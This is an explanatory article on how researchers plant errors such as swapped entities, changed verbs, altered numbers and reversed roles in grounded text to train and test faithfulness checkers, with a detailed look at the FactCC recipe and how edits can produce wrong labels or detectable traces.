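# Testing faithfulness checkers with planted errors: changed entities, changed verbs and other edits to grounded text

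## Faithfulness, hallucination and planted errors

Planting errors tests whether an automatic checker detects text that departs from its source. A researcher takes a sentence that a document supports, changes a name, a verb, a number or other content, and sees whether the checker's verdict changes. The main experiments began in 2019 with summaries of news articles and have since spread to dialogue systems and, in 2026, to scientific peer reviews. Researchers also use the same edited sentences to train checkers, which has different requirements.

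The field uses its terms loosely, so this section defines a few. The source is the document, passage or record that a text should be based on. The claim is the text being checked against the source, such as a sentence, a whole summary or a chatbot's reply. A claim is faithful if the source supports all of it, and any content the source does not support is a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts every unsupported stretch of words as a hallucination but exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document, so a faithful summary does not have to copy the document's wording. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea in logical notation, where a claim s is faithful to a source D when D ⊨ s, meaning that D logically implies s.

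This definition does not depend on whether the text is true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news article about asylum seekers that quoted a "Mr Juncker". The summarisation model BART expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article, so the summary is true but unfaithful.

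Such additions are common. Among 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 BART summaries, Cao and colleagues labelled 15.5% as true but unsupported, and another 14.8% as unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of unsupported additions were wrong, but they judged whole summaries, and one false detail was enough for a summary to fail.

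Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to add true information that is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues thought it acceptable if it makes for a better summary. For chatbot replies, *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2022) counts unverifiable content as a failure even if it is true. Either policy is defensible, but mixing them distorts a measurement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones on 900 question-and-answer pairs. Labelling methods that come close to strict faithfulness err mainly by raising false alarms when they are scored against human judgments of factual correctness.

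### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues also divided errors by where the material comes from. An intrinsic error combines material from the source wrongly, and an extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. In their example, an article reports Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and one system's summary includes the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not call him a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but not in the article, so that error is extrinsic. Across 500 BBC articles and four systems, 17 to 20% of the summaries contained an intrinsic error and 63 to 72% an extrinsic one. The journalists' own one-line summaries did no better on extrinsic content (73%), because they were written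 as opening sentences and included background that the rest of the article lacked.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the benchmark HalluLens instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that lacks support in the model's training data. The choice of definition can change how an answer is classified. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year. That paper classes the answer as intrinsic because it conflicts with the context, but under the 2020 definition it is extrinsic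 because the context does not contain 1998.

Where an error's material comes from and whether the error contradicts the source are separate questions. The article on Goldsmith neither supports nor rules out the claim that Khan once held the office. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary that credits the fighter Conor McGregor with his opponent's eighth title defence. This error also reuses material from the source, but it directly contradicts the source. Experiments with planted errors mostly keep the older, origin-based sense, because whoever makes the edit has to get the replacement word from somewhere.

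### The checkers

A checker is any metric or model that judges whether a claim is faithful to a source. Metrics return a score. Other checkers, often called critics, are classifiers trained to label claims or parts of claims. Testing the checker, rather than the system whose text it checks, is called meta-evaluation. Five families of checker come up repeatedly.

The oldest metrics measure word overlap. ROUGE counts the single words and word pairs that two texts share, and measures the longest sequence of words common to both. Researchers usually use it to compare a machine's summary with a person's, but Dziri and colleagues also used it to compare a reply with its source.

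Embedding metrics do not require words to match exactly. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and then measures how close the vectors from one text are to those from the other.

Question-answering metrics use one model to write questions about the claim and another to answer them from the source. The claim loses points where those answers disagree with it. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) built such a metric for summaries in *FEQA*.

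Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI classifier can check faithfulness by taking the source as the first text and the claim as the second. The score is the probability it assigns to entailment.

The newest family of checkers uses prompted large language models. The model receives the source, the claim and instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, and returns a verdict. It needs no special training.

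These methods vary in how well they agree with people. On the BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between an NLI classifier's scores and human faithfulness labels, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the versions of ROUGE, 0.19 for BERTScore and 0.04 for question answering. They traced question answering's low correlation partly to the questions. One summary called a man a "Star Wars actor" and said he had been locked in a caravan. The question generated from it asked who had been locked in, and the source gave the expected name, so the doubtful description was never checked. Durmus and colleagues got better results with their own version of question answering, especially on heavily reworded summaries, so the problem may be more with how the questions are made than with the method itself.

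By 2025 prompted language models had overtaken specially trained checkers. In a test by Ding and colleagues on newly collected summaries, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences), while the best specially trained checker, Lynx 70B, reached 66.1%. GPT-5 still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences, and DeepSeek-V3 missed 79%. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat language models as interchangeable judges.

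### Why researchers plant errors

Natural errors, the ones that models make in ordinary use, are the obvious test material, but they are slow to label because somebody has to read each claim against its source. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes per example in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Paid crowd workers took nearly as long, 225 seconds, in an experiment that Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. That team had hoped to crowdsource a large labelled set, but the workers' agreement was too low to rely on, so the team labelled the data themselves. They cite an earlier study in which agreement reached a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) only with twelve judgments per example.

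Published benchmarks have the same problem. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 of them, used language models to flag 344 as suspicious, and had those checked by hand. In the first round, two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the flagged examples, which overstates the general level of disagreement because these examples were already suspicious. After a second round, 117 labels were found to be wrong and 159 examples ambiguous, together about 16% of the 1,749. When these were corrected or removed, the specially trained checker MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth.

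Some of this disagreement would remain even with more careful annotators. One of the sources used by Ding and colleagues describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A summary calls him the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows that the winner gets the jacket sees a faithful paraphrase, while a reader who doesn't know this sees an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues gave a sentence s a separate label when the source D does not imply it alone but does when combined with outside knowledge E (D ⊭ s, E ∪ D ⊨ s). About 9% of the 2,044 sentences in their benchmark received this label, which would also fit the Juncker summary.

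Natural errors are also spread very unevenly. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people sort the errors in 2,250 machine summaries by type. Among summaries of BBC articles, 92% contained an error, most often material from outside the article or a wrong entity. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the figure was 43%, and the most common errors were wrong entities and pronouns that referred to the wrong person or to nobody. That figure ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the system, so a checker's average score on such data depends heavily on which systems wrote the summaries. The annotators also agreed less on the type of error (kappa 0.39) than on whether a sentence was faithful (kappa 0.58).

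Better summarisers make the shortage worse. Ding and colleagues found that 32% of sentences from the small model Qwen3-8B were unfaithful, compared with 6% from GPT-5 and 3% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At GPT-5's rate, finding a hundred errors of any kind would require checking about 1,700 sentences, which would take more than a hundred hours at four minutes per sentence. Finding a hundred errors of one particular type would take far longer.

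A planted error avoids most of this, because the person or program that makes it knows where it is and what kind it is. In one pair from *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), a news summary valued the seized drugs at more than $105 million, in line with the article. An annotator changed the figure to $250 million, taking the number from a seizure of 250 kilograms of cocaine elsewhere in the article. The result is an intrinsic error, and the two summaries form a minimal pair, identical except for one edit. If a metric scores them differently, the edit is the only possible reason. Two natural summaries would also differ in length, style and number of mistakes, any of which might affect the score. Experimenters can also plant errors of rare types. By asking for each type in turn, Ma and colleagues obtained between 76 and 128 examples of each of their seven types.

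A program can plant errors in large numbers with little effort. Kryściński and colleagues used this approach to generate just over a million training examples from news articles, and recorded the position of each change. But errors made this way follow rules that someone chose. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that such benchmarks may contain traces of how they were built, so a good score may not carry over to the errors real models make. They also describe an intermediate method, used for the dataset PsiloQA, in which researchers asked a model questions while withholding the text it needed, then collected what it invented. The model produced these errors itself, but under unusual conditions.

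### Training a checker and testing one

Researchers can use planted errors to train a checker or to test it. Training on them is useful if the checker then gets better at detecting natural errors, and Kryściński and colleagues showed that it can. They trained the language model BERT on their million examples and tested it on 503 sentences produced by real summarisers. Its balanced accuracy was 74%. BERT trained on existing NLI or fact-checking data scored about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

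The 74% is one checker's score on natural errors, so it does not show that planted errors resemble natural ones closely enough to serve as a test. For a test to work, checkers that do well on planted errors must also do well on natural ones, in roughly the same order. Training on planted errors can succeed without this relation. A million clumsy name swaps may teach a model to compare the names in a claim with those in the source, and this will help even if most real mistakes are subtler. A test made of the same swaps could fail to distinguish between checkers, since all of them might catch the swaps while differing widely on other errors.

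Dziri and colleagues built a dialogue training set of about 8,000 examples, in which unsupported replies were created partly by swapping entities and replacing verbs. One classifier trained on this set reached an F1 score (which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are right) of 45.9% on replies from real dialogue systems, compared with 34.6% when trained on standard NLI data. Despite this improvement, the classifier still misjudged many natural replies, and testing it on more examples built the same way as the training set would not have revealed this.

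Tests that use the same procedure to create both the training and the test examples are common, but they are the least trustworthy kind, because a checker can score well by recognising the procedure. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of medical text processing, warns that models trained on synthetic text can do worse on real text in ways that synthetic test data will not reveal. It recommends training on synthetic data and testing on real data, which few of the studies it covers had done.

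In *HalluPeer* (2026), which plants errors in scientific peer reviews, changing the language model that inserted the errors moved the checkers' F1 on the main task by only 0.01 to 0.02. This is some evidence that the checkers don't rely on one model's quirks, although the error types and the procedure stayed the same. The researchers then tested the checkers on 1,161 real reviews, in which they had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best checker caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to each of the remaining reviews, the checker also raised about 250 false alarms.

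The share of unfaithful examples in the training data may be part of the explanation. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a checker trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, flagged too many hallucinations on data where they are rare, and one trained on summaries with few hallucinations flagged too few. Researchers who plant errors choose this share themselves. Kryściński and colleagues made half of their training examples unfaithful, while 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful.

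## What changing an entity or a verb does to a sentence's meaning

Replacing a word in a supported sentence does not always make the sentence unsupported. Suppose the whole source is "Marta Ruiz sold the Lisbon warehouse to Halden Ltd in March 2021", and the claim starts as an exact copy. After an edit to the claim, the source may entail it, contradict it, or do neither. The NLI label for the last case is "neutral".

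Contradicted and open claims are both hallucinations, so an edit works as a planted error whenever the source stops entailing the sentence.

| Edit | Relation to the source | Usable as a planted error? |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon → Porto | Contradicted if there was one warehouse, otherwise open | Yes |
| March 2021 → 2021 | Entailed | No |
| Marta Ruiz → Ruiz | Entailed | No |
| sold to → bought from | Contradicted if there was one deal, otherwise open | Yes |
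| sold → leased | Open | Yes |
| sold → transferred | Entailed | No |
| sold → tried to sell | Disputable | Better avoided |
| sold → did not sell | Contradicted | Yes |
| Seller and buyer swapped | Contradicted if there was one deal, otherwise open | Yes |
| Seller and buyer swapped, and sold to → bought from | Entailed | No |

### Entities

Changing Lisbon to Porto may not contradict the source, even though it looks like the safest edit in the table. Ruiz might have owned a warehouse in each city and sold both to Halden. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, discuss the same problem using two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. If annotators always assume that two sentences describe the same event, they have to label unrelated sentences as contradictions,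 such as, in their example, one about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court and one about somebody's sandwich at lunch. If annotators never assume it, only sweeping general statements can contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem in their dataset by having both sentences describe the same photo. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract writing, such as government documents, and its annotators agreed better than expected.

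De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning point out in *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008) that two texts can contradict each other only if they describe the same event. A test of faithfulness can mostly ignore whether they do, because a claim can lack support whichever event it describes. For example, a claim that a Porto warehouse was sold is unsupported if the source doesn't report that sale.

Many faithfulness checkers are NLI classifiers trained on pairs that were labelled on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested such models on pairs where that assumption often fails. They paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that were probably about something else, and judged 905 of the 1,143 pairs to be neutral. A model trained on five NLI datasets labelled only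 54% of those 905 as neutral. Its contradiction labels were correct 16% of the time and its entailment labels 26%. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a prompted language model, the figures were 37% and 57% respectively. These results overstate how often the mistake happens in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs that another NLI model had already labelled as entailed or contradicted. False entailments are the more worrying error for faithfulness checking. In a long article about several property deals, for example, a checker could accept a sentence about one warehouse as support for a claim about another.

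The two shortened entities in the table only lose detail. "2021" follows from "March 2021", and "Ruiz" follows from "Marta Ruiz" as long as the source mentions only one Ruiz. If her brother Pedro also appears, the claim becomes ambiguous.

A replacement can come from inside the source or outside it. The invented sentence names only one city, but suppose the next sentence said that Halden already had a depot in Faro. Changing Lisbon to Faro would then be an intrinsic error, and changing it to Porto would be an extrinsic one. *BioNLI* (2022), a dataset built from the conclusions of biomedical abstracts, has one edit that takes another entity of the same type from the supporting text and a second that takes one from elsewhere. Both edits have the same effect on meaning, but a checker that only looks for the claim's words in the source will catch the change to Porto and miss the change to Faro.

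### Verbs

The edit to "leased" shows why the open case needs its own label. Ruiz could have leased the warehouse to Halden early in March and sold it to them at the end of the month. The source neither supports this nor rules it out, so the edit is a sound planted error but not a contradiction. The fact-checking dataset *COVID-Fact* (2021) includes a claim that a vaccine triggers "rare allergic reactions" and labels the version with "systemic" in place of "rare" as its negation. A reaction can be both rare and systemic, so the original claim doesn't refute the new one, though it doesn't support it either. The same dataset has a much clearer reversal, in which spraying that will "prevent" the spread of the virus becomes spraying that will "facilitate" it.

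"Transferred" is a broader word than "sold": whoever sells a building transfers it, so the source still entails the claim.

"Tried to sell" is harder to classify. Taken literally, it is compatible with the source, and most people who sell a building have tried to. But readers will normally infer that the sale failed, because a writer who knew it had succeeded would have said so. Linguists call this an implicature. One annotator may reasonably go by the literal meaning and another by the implicature, so the sentence makes a poor test item. The opposite edit avoids this problem, because a source that says only that Ruiz tried to sell doesn't support "sold" on either reading.

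Negating a sentence produces the clearest contradiction and one of the easiest to detect. De Marneffe and colleagues group negation with antonyms and mismatched numbers as sources of contradiction that a program can often find without fully analyzing the meaning of the sentences.

### Swapped roles

Swapping the seller and the buyer gives "Halden Ltd sold the Lisbon warehouse to Marta Ruiz in March 2021". Every word of the source is still there, so a metric that counts shared single words gives both sentences the same score.

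Researchers have labelled such swaps differently. De Marneffe and colleagues mark "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as contradictory because the two are extremely unlikely to be true together, though they concede that each person might have sold the other a boat. Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, label "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and its reversal neutral. The difference doesn't matter for faithfulness, since the swapped sentence is not entailed under either label. Models of the time, however, often treated it as entailed. When Mitra and colleagues trained BERT on Bowman's data alone, it got 21% of their role-swap test right, and adding swapped examples to the training data raised that to 72%.

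Swapping the subject and object of a sentence doesn't always change its meaning. If Marta Ruiz married João Pires, then João Pires married Marta Ruiz. "Married", "met" and "is a cousin of" are symmetric relations, meaning that R(x, y) always implies R(y, x). A program that swaps the names in such a sentence and labels the result unfaithful will mislabel a true sentence. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) created intrinsic errors for dialogue in *Neural Path Hunter* by swapping subject and object. They count the reversal of "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" as an error because the relation "is not bidirectional".

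Swapping the buyer and seller in a sentence about a sale changes its meaning, unless "sell" also becomes its converse, "buy". McKenna, Guillou and colleagues (2021), in *Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering*, write the rule as BUY(x, y) ⊨ SELL.TO(y, x), which means that if Google bought YouTube, YouTube was sold to Google. So "Halden Ltd bought the Lisbon warehouse from Marta Ruiz" is faithful, although both the verb and the order of the names differ from the source. A program that applies several edits in a row can therefore undo an error it planted.

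### Where wrong labels come from

An edited sentence s′ is a planted error only if the source D does not imply it (D ⊭ s′). A program can easily verify that s′ and the original sentence are different strings, but this is a much weaker condition.

Changing an entity doesn't always make a sentence unsupported. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, searched 117 million web pages for pairs of statements that gave different answers to the same question, such as where Mozart was born. Of 8,844 pairs that looked contradictory, 110 (1.2%) really were. The rest included synonyms (he died of renal failure, or of kidney failure), places inside other places (Salzburg and Austria) and different people with the same name. For similar reasons, changing "Lisbon" to "Portuguese" leaves the claim about the warehouse supported, and so does changing "Halden Ltd" to another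 name for the same company. The 1.2% figure doesn't carry over to planted errors, because a randomly chosen replacement is seldom a synonym, and because two statements about different John Smiths can both be true without either supporting the other.

A list of broader terms would catch some of these cases, but it would have to account for negation. If the source said that Ruiz had sold no property in Lisbon, changing Lisbon to Portugal would make the claim unsupported, since she might have sold something in Porto.

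Other wrong labels arise because many relations have more than one true answer. Ritter and colleagues call a relation functional if it allows only one:

∀x, y₁, y₂: R(x, y₁) ∧ R(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

"Was born in" is functional for cities, meaning that a person can have only one city of birth, while "visited" is not. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) handled this with handwritten lists. It treated a change from liking something to disliking it as a contradiction, and a change from having a pet to having a sibling as neutral. It assumed that changing an entity produced a contradiction only for certain relations.

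A replacement that happens to be true is still a faithfulness error unless the source supports it, so replacements taken from the source are riskier than replacements from outside it. If a later paragraph reports that Ruiz also sold Halden a warehouse in Faro that month, changing Lisbon to Faro gives a supported sentence. *CLIFF* (2021), which trains summarisers on corrupted summaries, replaces entities with others of the same type from the article. Its example may contain this mistake. An owl found in Flintshire becomes an owl found in Bettisfield, a village in the historic county of Flintshire. If the article mentions the village because the owl was found there, the edited sentence is still correct and is more precise than the original.

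McKenna and colleagues estimated how much such labels distort a result. They generated true-or-false questions from news stories, making the false ones by replacing a verb with a more specific one, such as "inherit from" for "receive from". For each of three versions of their system, they then examined 100 apparent mistakes in which it had answered "true" to a question labelled false. Depending on the version, 9% to 32% of the answers were right and the labels wrong. In one case, the news said that profits had fallen and the "false" question was whether they had declined. The share of bad labels among all the questions must be lower, since these percentages cover only the system's apparent mistakes. But as checkers improve and make fewer real mistakes, bad labels account for a larger share of the apparent ones.

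Filtering edits with an NLI model does not ensure that they contradict the original text. *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) compared three ways of negating 100 claims. One method chose the replacement that an NLI model scored as most contradictory, but human annotators found that some of the resulting claims still followed from the originals. Substituting related concepts from a medical vocabulary produced fewer of these failed negations.

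### Why verbs are harder to edit by rule

A program can replace "Lisbon" with "Porto" without changing the rest of the sentence, but it can seldom do the same with a verb. Dictionaries of opposites list base forms, so a program replacing "sold" has to reduce it to "sell", look up the opposite, "buy", and change that to "bought". The result, "Marta Ruiz bought the Lisbon warehouse to Halden Ltd", is still ungrammatical because "buy" takes "from" where "sell" takes "to".

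Verbs also restrict the number and kind of participants they can take. "Sell" needs a seller that can own things, and "die" takes only one participant. To find verbs whose roles a program could safely swap, Mitra and colleagues used VerbNet, a lexicon that records which roles each class of verbs takes and what kind of thing can fill them. They found 646 verbs with two roles open to the same kind of entity, such as "give", whose giver and recipient must both be living beings or organisations. VerbNet's example sentences yielded only 89 usable templates, so the researchers took more material from another annotated corpus.

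The right replacement for a verb also depends on its sense. McKenna and colleagues contrast running a company with running code, which have different implications and therefore different opposites. When they looked up replacements in WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words by meaning, they used only the first sense listed for each verb. This shortcut is reasonable, but it gives the wrong replacement whenever the text uses a different sense.

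They had considered using antonyms but decided that WordNet had too few. In *Computing Lexical Contrast*, Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) found that WordNet did not list as antonyms more than 90% of the contrasting word pairs in vocabulary questions from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Mohammad and colleagues don't consider this a fault in WordNet, since many words contrast without being opposites, such as "tropical" and "cold". Their automatic method for finding contrasts did worse on verbs than on nouns. Even replacing a word with its listed antonym may not produce a contradiction. They describe a classification in which "buy" and "sell" are reverses, like "attack" and "defend", and the same person can do both.

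A language model can rewrite as much of the sentence as a new verb requires. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) prompts a model to pick a verb and write a contradiction by changing it. In one of the worked examples, "convinced Vandegrift that the ridge was a good location" becomes "made Vandegrift doubt that", which a dictionary lookup would not have produced. The drawback is some loss of control over how much of the sentence changes.

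### Traces of the edit

An edit that makes a sentence unfaithful is still a bad test if a checker can spot the error without reading the source. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a random verb that produces a sentence in which Google detonates YouTube. A model will reject the sentence because the words don't belong together, regardless of what is in the news story. They therefore discarded any replacement that never occurred with those participants in their news corpus, which eliminated 76.8% of the candidates. Reversing the sentence about *Crescendo* has a similar flaw, because the book then writes its author. An edit can also conflict with the rest of the sentence. In another example from the 2023 prompts, lobsters retain their exoskeleton "in a process called ecdysis (moulting)", which a reader can tell is wrong by knowing that moulting means shedding it.

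Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, wrote editing rules with traces in mind. To train a detector of hallucinated translations from Sinhala, they corrupted correct English translations in five ways. Four of these edit particular words:

- An entity gives way to another with the same label (person, organisation, place, date and so on), drawn from a pool built from 2,000 of the translations.
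- One content word gives way to a WordNet antonym. Adjectives and adverbs qualify, but verbs and nouns only when uninflected, so that the dictionary form fits. "Be", "have" and "do" are excluded.
- The subject and object of a verb change places, unless either is a pronoun.
- A whole number goes up or down by a random amount, at most 10 or 20% of its value, whichever is larger, or gains an extra digit.

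The pronoun rule exists because English pronouns change form with their grammatical role. Swapping the pronouns in "She contacted him" gives "Him contacted she", an obvious error. The grammar filter run afterwards might not have removed that sentence, because it removed only sentences with more than two errors. The filter rejected 109 of 32,686 corrupted sentences.

Applied to the Ruiz sentence, these rules can fail to produce a plausible false claim. The entity rule could change Lisbon to Porto, which makes the claim false, or to Portugal, which has the same kind of label but leaves the claim true. The antonym rule skips "sold" because it is in the past tense, as are most verbs in news reports. The swap rule exchanges the subject and the direct object, giving "The Lisbon warehouse sold Marta Ruiz to Halden Ltd", which passes the filter because it is grammatical. Because 20% of 2021 is 404,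 the number rule could move the sale to March 2400. The rules do work on sentences that suit them, and the study's own example, "The manager contacted the client", swaps well.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke treat the output of these four edits as "hallucinations by construction", so an edit like Lisbon to Portugal stays wrongly labelled as a hallucination. For the fifth kind of corruption, in which a translation model rewrites the sentence with a lot of randomness, they had to work out which words had changed. They exempted a new word if its spelling was at least 0.80 similar to a nearby word in the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. This exempts "color" for "colour" (0.91), but "stated" for "said" scores 0.60 and stays marked as a hallucination, though the meaning is the same. By the same formula, "disbelieves" for "believes" scores 0.84 and would pass as harmless, though it means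 the opposite. In a sample of 20 exempted words scoring between 0.80 and 0.90, only 11 were variants of the original word.

They retrained the detector on the English alone to measure the traces that remained. Without the source, it still ranked a random corrupted sentence above a random faithful one about 85% of the time, compared with 97% for the full detector and 50% for guessing. They attribute this result to odd antonyms and clumsy phrasing in the rewritten sentences. On this dataset, then, a checker must score above 85% before its score is any evidence that it uses the source.

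## FactCC: training a checker on swapped entities, numbers and pronouns

The swaps that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke applied to translations in 2026 closely resemble an older method for news summaries. Kryściński and colleagues at the software company Salesforce used that method in 2019 to make the million training examples for FactCC, their BERT-based checker.

### The recipe

The FactCC team first studied the mistakes of existing summarisers. Most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. Wrong negations and violations of common sense were rarer. Pagnoni and colleagues later found a similar pattern in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the kind that FactCC targets. Summarisers of the time also copied heavily, usually rewording one sentence or a short stretch of the article, so the team used article sentences in place of summary sentences and needed no summaries to make the training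 data.

For each article, the program follows these steps:

1. It picks a sentence at random and stores it with the article, labelled "consistent".
2. It paraphrases the sentence by translating it into another language and back into English, and stores the result, also labelled "consistent".
3. It takes each of these two sentences, applies four kinds of error-making edit, one at a time, and stores the results as "inconsistent".
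4. It duplicates or deletes random words in the claims, whatever their label.

| Edit | Example from the paper | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | "three city officials" → "three municipal officials" | Consistent |
| Entity swap | coach "Guy Luzon" → coach "Bordeaux" | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | "$12.6million" → "$3.45million" | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" → "your estranged wife" | Inconsistent |
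| Negation | "Snow was predicted" → "Snow wasn't predicted" | Inconsistent |
| Noise | "Snow was predicted" → "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

To swap entities and numbers, FactCC uses a tagging program to find the names and numbers in both the claim and the article, then replaces a random one in the claim with a different one from the article. Because the replacement comes from the article, these swaps can produce only intrinsic errors. For pronoun swaps, FactCC replaces a pronoun with another that has the same grammatical role, such as one possessive with another.

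Negation is the only edit that changes a verb phrase. The program looks for an auxiliary such as "was" or "has" and adds "not" or "n't", or removes the negation if one is already there. It never replaces a main verb, so no training example turns "sold" into "leased". It also can't negate a sentence that has no auxiliary, such as "Marta Ruiz sold the Lisbon warehouse".

The program adds noise because summarisers sometimes repeat or drop words, and a checker shouldn't mistake a repeated word for a factual error. Claims with both labels receive noise, so a repeated word doesn't reveal the label. Deleting words at random is riskier because if the program deletes the "not" from a faithful claim, the claim becomes false but keeps its "consistent" label.

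The full recipe would produce up to eight inconsistent claims for every two consistent ones. Only 50.2% of the 1,003,355 claims in the finished set were inconsistent, so either many edits had nothing to change or the team discarded some of the results.

### Back-translation

Without paraphrases, nearly every consistent claim would match a sentence in the article word for word, and a checker could learn to treat any rewording as an error. Back-translation supplies consistent claims in different words. The program also plants errors in the paraphrases, so a checker can't tell from rewording alone whether a claim is consistent. The team used Google's translation service with French, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian because translation systems handled those languages well.

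The method assumes that back-translation preserves a sentence's meaning, but the paper's own example shows how the meaning can change. In the original sentence, prosecutors released "the picture" in support of bribery charges. In the back-translated version, they issued "photos" to support bribery "allegations". The second change is harmless, since a charge is a kind of allegation. But "the picture" doesn't imply several photos, so under a strict definition of faithfulness the new claim is unsupported unless the article mentions more of them elsewhere, and the program labels it consistent either way.

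Translation models can also introduce errors. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke used one with the randomness turned up to create hallucinations. They kept only 11,388 of 31,768 rewrites, mostly because the others were too close to the original, as measured by BERTScore, to count as errors. FactCC uses translation more carefully, but has no comparable filter to catch paraphrases that change the meaning.

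### Errors that show without the article

In the entity-swap example, a football article attributes a statement to "Charlton coach Guy Luzon", and the edited claim attributes it to "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A reader can spot the error without the article, because Bordeaux is a city and a football club, not a person. The recipe allows this swap because it puts people, places and institutions into one group of names. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of summarisation metrics, avoided the problem by swapping an entity only for another of the same type. The pronoun swap has a similar weakness, because "your estranged wife" is an odd phrase in a news report whatever the facts.

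Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, measured how well such oddities reveal planted errors. They trained classifiers to detect FactCC's planted errors from the claim, without the article. The best classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Even a simple model that averages a claim's word vectors, ignoring word order, reached 60%, so some individual words must be clues. "Wasn't" is a plausible one, since the negation edit adds it far more often than it removes it.

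A checker can therefore get most of the training labels right by learning to recognise odd sentences. FactCC's results on real summaries suggest that it learned more than this. But recognising odd sentences doesn't help a checker catch a fluent mistake, such as one that names the wrong coach.

### The test on real summaries

On the 503 sentences that Kryściński and colleagues labelled by hand, FactCC easily beat BERT models trained on MNLI, a broad-coverage inference dataset from 2017, or FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The published 2020 version of the paper adds a test on summaries of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. The table gives balanced accuracy (50% is chance).

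| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail, 2019 preprint | CNN/Daily Mail, 2020 version | BBC, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.51% | 51.39% | 59.92% |
| FEVER | 52.07% | 52.07% | 55.23% |
| Planted errors (FactCC) | 74.15% | 72.65% | 54.11% |

The small differences between the two versions probably come from a correction. Kryściński and colleagues note in their code repository that they fixed some examples with misaligned file paths and recalculated the scores.

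In the preprint, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74% but an F1 score of only 0.51, because few of the test sentences contain errors. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) counts 62 inconsistent sentences and 441 consistent ones. With these counts, the two scores imply that FactCC caught 36 of the inconsistent sentences and wrongly flagged 43 of the consistent ones, so more than half of the sentences it flagged were consistent. The models trained on MNLI and FEVER had F1 scores below 0.09, equivalent to catching about three inconsistent sentences each.

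The 2020 version gives an F1 of 0.86 for both FactCC and the MNLI model, evidently calculated differently. These figures are close to plain accuracy, and a checker that accepted every sentence would be 88% accurate, so they barely measure how well either model finds errors.

The order reverses on the BBC summaries, where FactCC does worst. Kryściński and colleagues had expected this, because people wrote the claims in MNLI and FEVER in their own words, while the FactCC recipe rewords only one sentence at a time. BBC summaries often condense several parts of an article into a single sentence. Maynez and colleagues also found that most of these summaries contain extrinsic errors, meaning information that isn't in the article, and FactCC's entity and number swaps don't produce errors of this kind.

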